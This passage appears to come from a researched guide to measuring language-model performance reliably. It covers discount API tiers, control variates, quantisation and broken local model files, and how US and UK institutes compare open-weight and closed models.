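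Timeouts can bias a score even when the model is identical. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. The true score is 78%. If half the hard questions time out and the researcher leaves them out, the score rises to 83%. OpenAI warns that timeouts are more likely on Flex and suggests raising the limit from the default 10 minutes to 15.

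Retrying failed requests in the standard tier prevents gaps in the data but mixes answers from two services. Google's example code does this after three failed attempts. The response header in Google's API shows which tier handled each request, so researchers can check whether results differ for the retried questions.

A discount tier is usually acceptable if every condition in the experiment uses it. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) describes an exploratory experiment that ran one method on the standard API and a method that used more tokens on the batch API. Any difference between the tiers would have looked like a difference between the methods. The second experiment avoided this problem by using the batch API throughout.

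Combining several cost-saving measures is also likely to make it harder to match other people's scores. For instance, *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) tested o3 and o4-mini through the batch API with reasoning effort set to low. If another team got different results with the standard API and default effort, it would need a further run to tell which change was responsible.

Half-price official tiers also give researchers less reason to use shadow APIs, except in countries where the developer doesn't sell access. Researchers there are usually better off using an open-weight model.

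### Using a cheap model to sharpen an expensive score

A researcher who can't afford to run the expensive model on the whole benchmark can run a cheap model on every question and the expensive one on a random subset. The cheap model's answers show whether the subset happened to be easier or harder than the full benchmark, and the researcher adjusts the expensive model's score accordingly:

estimate = E(n) + β · (C(N) − C(n))

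E(n) is the expensive model's score on the *n* questions in the subset, C(n) is the cheap model's score on the same questions, and C(N) is its score on all *N*. The factor β sets the size of the correction. Its best value is ρ · σ(E)/σ(C), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions, and σ(E) and σ(C) are the standard deviations of those results.

Suppose the expensive model scores 80% on 200 questions. The cheap model scores 73% on those questions but 70% on all 2,000, so the subset is probably a little easier than the full set. With ρ = 0.6, β is about 0.52, and the estimate of the expensive model's score on the full set falls to 80 − 0.52 × 3 = 78.4%.

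The variance of the estimate is

σ²/n × [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

where σ² is the variance of the expensive model's results. For n = 200, N = 2,000, ρ = 0.6 and 80% accuracy, the term in brackets is 1 − 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.676. The standard error falls from 2.8 to 2.3 points, as if the researcher had tested the expensive model on 296 questions.

At the prices of the medical device calls, running 200 questions on GPT-6 Astra would cost $57, and running 2,000 on GPT-6 Luna would cost about $6. Spending that $6 on Astra instead would pay for 22 more questions and lower the standard error only to 2.7. Running all 2,000 questions on Astra would lower it to 0.9 but cost $571.

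Statisticians call this method control variates. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applies it to head-to-head comparisons of language models and describes a closely related method, prediction-powered inference. The cheap model doesn't have to be accurate, because a constant error appears in both C(N) and C(n) and cancels out. It may also come from another developer. An open-weight model on the researcher's own machine is a good choice, since its weights can't change during the study.

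The gain depends on the correlation, which researchers can estimate from the subset. At ρ = 0.3, the standard error in the example would fall only to 2.7 points. A very weak model can't correlate strongly with a good one when each answer is scored as right or wrong. If the expensive model scores 80% and the cheap one 50%, ρ can't exceed 0.5. The gain is also smaller on short benchmarks. With 100 of 500 agent tasks and ρ = 0.6, the standard error falls from 4.0 to 3.4 points.

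The subset has to be random. The first 200 questions in a file may all cover the same subject, and a researcher who picks questions that look interesting will bias the result. The cheap model should run with the same settings on every question, because the effect of a change in settings between the subset and the rest would not cancel out.

This design reduces sampling error but doesn't show how the provider serves the expensive model. If Astra's endpoint ran a quantised copy, the design would give a more precise estimate of that copy's score.

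### When an open-weight model is the sounder choice

An open-weight model is often a better choice than a closed one for studying language models in general, such as whether a new prompting method helps or why models make a certain mistake. Researchers can keep the weights, precision and software fixed, and other groups can repeat the work years later. Each run also costs less, so the same budget buys a larger sample.

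Using open-weight models can save a lot of money, even through commercial hosts. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, running an open-weight model cost between $0.78 and $2.98. The same number of tokens would have cost about $12 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and $57 on Claude Opus 4.8, so the public leaderboard is limited to open-weight models. Willison describes a chart on which DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about $0.028 per task, while the models that beat it cost between $0.40 and $3. Researchers who use a host still need to check the host's model against the published weights.

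A study of an open-weight model may not answer a question about systems people actually use. Someone who wants to know how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice has to test ChatGPT, including its hidden prompts and filters. An open-weight model is also a poor substitute for measuring the most advanced capabilities, since the best closed models are some months ahead. In these cases, a small and imprecise study of the closed system is more useful than a precise study of an open-weight model.

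Many projects can use both open-weight and closed models. A team might develop a prompting method on an open-weight model, find that it raises accuracy by 10 points, and then test 200 questions on a closed model with and without the method. If 20% of outcomes differ, the team has about a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point gain. The 400 calls would cost about $114 on GPT-6 Astra at the earlier price. If the gain were only 2 points, this test would be too small to confirm it, and the team should limit its claim to the open-weight model.

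## Comparing closed models with open-weight models run locally

A team that compares scores from closed and open-weight models knows far more about how the open-weight models were run. It chooses their precision, prompt and software, although limited memory often forces it to use a 4-bit copy. The closed model runs at an unknown precision, and its provider may add hidden prompts, tools, filters and more reasoning than the local hardware allows.

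People compare closed models with open-weight models run locally to find out which weights are better or which available system works better on their hardware and budget. The answers can differ, because a closed service can be the better system without having better weights. The first question matters to people studying training methods or how far open developers trail closed ones, and the second to people choosing a product.

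### Taking an 8-point gap apart

In an invented example, a closed model scores 82 through its API and a 4-bit copy of an open-weight model scores 74 on the team's machine. The open model scores 77 at release precision on the same machine and 79 on its developer's own API. The gap is then

82 − 74 = (77 − 74) + (79 − 77) + (82 − 79) = 3 + 2 + 3

Of the 8-point gap between the closed model's API and the 4-bit local copy, 3 points come from precision. Another 2 come from the serving setup, such as the prompt format and sampling settings, provided the developer's API runs the published weights at release precision. The remaining 3 are the difference between the two companies' APIs, which is the relevant gap for a customer choosing between them. The full 8 points are relevant to a user who would run the 4-bit copy at home.

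How the gap divides between setup and precision depends partly on which is changed first. If the 4-bit copy scored 77 with the developer's prompts and settings, the setup would account for 3 points and precision for 2.

Each step also has its own standard error, roughly √(*f*/*n*), where *f* is the share of questions with different outcomes and *n* is the number of questions. With 500 questions and 10% differing outcomes, the 95% margin is 2.8 points, so the 2-point step could be chance. Two unrelated models disagree more often. If they differ on 20% of questions, the margin is 3.9 points, and the last 3 points could be chance too. With 2,000 questions, the margins fall to 1.4 and 2.0 points.

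The team can't break down the closed model's 82 in the same way. It can change the reasoning effort, switch off optional tools and rewrite its own prompt, but it can't run the same weights at another precision or remove a hidden prompt. If the closed provider's setup also adds 2 points, the bare model would score 80, 3 points above the open model's 77. If the setup adds 5 points, the bare model would score 77, the same as the open model.

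The table shows how each difference between the two sides would bias the answers.

| Difference | Effect on "which weights are better?" | Effect on "which available system is better?" |
|---|---|---|
| The closed API runs a quantised copy of the original | Understates the closed model's weights | None, since customers get the same copy |
| The local copy is quantised | Understates the open model's weights | None for users who run the same copy |
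| The closed API adds prompts, tools or reasoning | Overstates the closed model's weights | None, if customers get the same additions |
| The closed score comes from the developer's tests at a higher precision than it serves | None | Overstates the closed service |

Unknown quantisation can't explain a closed model's lead. If the provider had quantised the model, its original weights would be further ahead than the scores suggest, though probably by less than a point for a careful 8-bit conversion. Hidden prompts and extra reasoning inflate the closed model's lead, and nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

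### What people run on their own machines

Local tools differ in the precision they use by default. Ollama and llama.cpp, popular on laptops and desktops, normally fetch a 4-bit file if the user gives only a model's name. Research software such as vLLM and transformers normally loads the developer's published files, often at 16 bits. Two papers that tested "Llama 3.1 8B, run locally" may therefore have used different files, one more than three times the size of the other.

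Readers can't always tell which model file a paper used. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the exact file, its precision and the serving program. They counted how many papers name the program, but nobody seems to have counted how many state the precision.

A file's label can misstate its precision. Patodiya (2026, *Broken on Arrival*) found that files labelled as 2-bit or 3-bit versions of a very small Qwen model used between 5.4 and 5.9 bits per weight. The model's weight matrices were the wrong shape for the low-bit format, so the conversion program stored many of them in a format with more bits.

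Some model files don't work at all. In August 2026 Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library, covering every eligible code-capable version of up to 8 GB in 15 model lines. Patodiya first gave each file 15 easy programming tasks and flagged it if it solved at most two while higher-precision versions of the same model typically solved at least eight. The flagged files were then tested on all 164 tasks of HumanEval+, a programming benchmark. Seven of the 305 files (2.3%) solved six tasks or fewer, and six of those seven files solved none.

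All seven files were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most four billion parameters, and they made up 15% of the 48 such files in the study. None crashed. When asked for a simple function, one wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of what the function should do, but no working code. A researcher who looked only at its score would have taken it for a very weak model.

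To find the cause, Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the developers' original weights. The rebuilt weights were identical to those in the library, so the library's files weren't corrupted. Whoever made them had converted the models without calibration, which uses sample text to protect the most important weights. With calibration, the 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved between 106 and 113 tasks, up from 0, compared with 132 for the library's 4-bit file. One of the 3-bit versions never solved more than 30.

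The same uncalibrated method worked on the smaller 1.5B model from that family, so the method alone doesn't predict which files will fail. A researcher can easily mistake such a failure for a limit of low precision. Patodiya cites a study that measured 0% for the 2-bit Qwen model through Ollama and attributed this to the precision, although the study may have used a different file.

Two other broken files, both volunteers' copies of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, had intact weights but lacked the template for formatting a conversation. With the right template, their scores rose from 16 and 18 tasks to 98 and 101. One was a 4-bit file, so a careless evaluator could have blamed quantisation for a loss of more than 80 tasks.

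The 2.3% figure counts only files that almost completely failed at programming when a higher-precision version worked. It excludes a group of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B files that did badly even at 16 bits. Patodiya also checked 66 files that had passed the first test and found no complete failures, but a file that had lost ten points would still have passed.

### Models released in four bits

The published reference weights for models such as Kimi K3 and gpt-oss are 4-bit, so testing the models in that format doesn't put them at a disadvantage. Converting the weights to 16 bits makes the files nearly four times as large without recovering any information.

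A model file labelled "4-bit" may not contain the weights the developer released, even if those were also 4-bit, because converting weights from one 4-bit format to another can change their values. Suppose a block of MXFP4 weights contains 0.5, 1.5, 4 and 6. An integer format with equal steps might use a step of 6/7, or about 0.86, and the weights would become 0.86, 1.71, 4.29 and 6.

Many of these models are too large for ordinary machines even at 4 bits. Kimi K2 Thinking takes about 594 GB, so it fits in 512 GB of memory only at a lower precision than the release. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists aggressive quantisation among the reasons large models now run on consumer hardware, and gives DeepSeek V4 Flash a score of 47 on the index it uses. That model's 284 billion parameters would take 142 GB at 4 bits, too much for a laptop with 128 GB. If the score comes from the released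 weights, it isn't the score of a version that fits in such a laptop's memory.

A similar problem affects estimates for gaming computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090, a top NVIDIA gaming card, could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its comparison includes models with about 33 billion parameters, which need 66 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter. The card has 32 GB, so a user would have to quantise them. If the scores come from unquantised models, the real lag is somewhat longer.

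### How government testers compare open and closed models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) documents its setup more carefully than most evaluators. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the Chinese open-weight model on its own servers at FP8 instead of the original 16 bits, because Z.ai seemed to serve the FP8 version. This makes the results more relevant to customers of Z.ai's service but slightly less useful for judging whose weights are better.

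CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, partly to check that quantisation hadn't significantly lowered performance. This is a good way to catch setup errors but a weak test for losses from quantisation. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so it reliably detects only drops of about 6 points or more. If Z.ai had also measured its scores at FP8, matching them would not show whether the conversion to FP8 lowered performance.

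The prompt probably affected the scores more than the precision did. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

CAISI tested the closed models through APIs. For the capability tests, it used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the safety filters applied to public customers. The results are therefore closer to a comparison of the models' weights than of the public services, although the precision at which the closed models ran is unknown.

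In computer security, a user whose requests a closed service blocks may get further with a weaker open-weight model. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and the unfiltered Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. But in a separate test of safeguards on ten of these tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused.

Developers' own comparisons can make an open model look much stronger than CAISI's do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private programming test. DeepSeek's published results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading closed models, whereas CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months. V4 Pro scored within a point of Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, but scored 44% on PortBench compared with 60% for Opus 4.6.

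Precision probably does not explain the disagreement over V4 Pro. DeepSeek released the model with 4-bit expert weights, and CAISI reproduced its GPQA score. The choice of benchmarks explains much more of the disagreement, and CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results.

CAISI's scale also allows a rough estimate of how much quantisation could affect such a gap. CAISI gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and calculates the chance of success as

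p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point gain means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro, which performed about as well as GPT-5, scored 800, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Leading closed models therefore gained roughly 54 points a month between August 2025 and April 2026. The fall from 77 to 74 in the invented example equals about 28 points, or two weeks of progress at that rate. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is also 28 points.

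An open-weight model can also be as opaque as a closed one for a while after its launch. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, covered Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due. The way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a few security tests, and their overall estimate of its security abilities rests on ExploitBench alone. Scores can also shift between official reports when a model's weights are public. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment, up from 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier.

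### Estimates of the gap in months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and estimates that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better, which favours open models. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the gap to six months.

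Differences in the index can reflect more than the models' weights. Epoch's data includes open models run through hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks as well as through the developers' own services. Some of the closed models were pre-release versions or ran in a web app. Every version of a model receives the same index value, whatever its reasoning effort. These differences probably matter little for an average gap of several months, but they make the index unsuitable for judging a gap of one or two points.

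Epoch warns that the true gap between open and closed models may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?* also found, across 17 benchmarks, that the gap was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on short security tasks, as CAISI did. On a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 matched the older Opus 4.5. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It used their developers' prices to compare costs but didn't run the models on those developers' services, so its estimate of $46 for a long GLM-5.2 run, against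 $85 for Opus, combines performance measured on one service with the price of another.

| Estimate | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | General capability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | General capability | About 6 months, similar to GPT-5.2 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Security | 4 to 7 months |
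| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Security | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates cover different models, dates and tests, so the table doesn't show a trend. Most of them describe the best open models running on powerful servers. A 4-bit copy of a smaller model on a desktop computer is further behind closed models.

### A procedure for local comparisons

A team can keep the two questions apart by testing the open model in stages:

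1. Run the open model at release precision with the developer's recommended prompt and settings, and try to reproduce at least one published score. If the model is too large for the team's machine, rent a server for a random subset of the questions.
2. Repeat the same questions at lower precisions, changing nothing else. For a 16-bit release, the steps might be 8, 4 and 3 bits. For Kimi K3 they start at MXFP4. Record the exact file and how its maker converted it, and try a few easy tasks first to catch broken files. Patodiya's 15 tasks took about 30 seconds per file.
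3. Give both models the same reasoning budget, and check how much they actually use. Pape and colleagues found that one model's replies to GPQA questions were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama than on the reference software. Report how many answers ran into the limit, because some quantised copies think for longer.
4. Test the closed model on the same questions within the same few days, with optional tools switched off and then, if users would have them, switched on.

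For agents, CAISI sets a budget in weighted tokens. Output tokens count in full, new input tokens count at 23%, and all input tokens, including repeated text, count at another 2%. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 300,000 new ones and processes 10 million input tokens in total uses 200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 469,000 weighted tokens, which is within the limit of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. Models divide text into tokens differently, so equal budgets don't allow exactly the same amount of reasoning.

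The results at lower precisions also help to show whether unknown quantisation of the closed model could change a conclusion. In the invented example, the open model lost 3 points at 4 bits. If the closed model had also lost 3 points to quantisation, its original version would score 85 and lead the open model at release precision by 8 points instead of 5. The team could still say that the closed model did better, but not how large the lead would be with its original weights.

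The conclusion should name the systems that the team tested:

| Scores | Conclusion they support |
|---|---|
| 82 and 74 | The closed API did 8 points better than this 4-bit file on the team's machine |
| 82 and 79 | The closed API did 3 points better than the open developer's API |
| 77 and 74 | This 4-bit conversion cost the open model 3 points |
| 82 and 77 | The closed API did 5 points better than the open model at release precision, with an unknown share due to the closed provider's setup |
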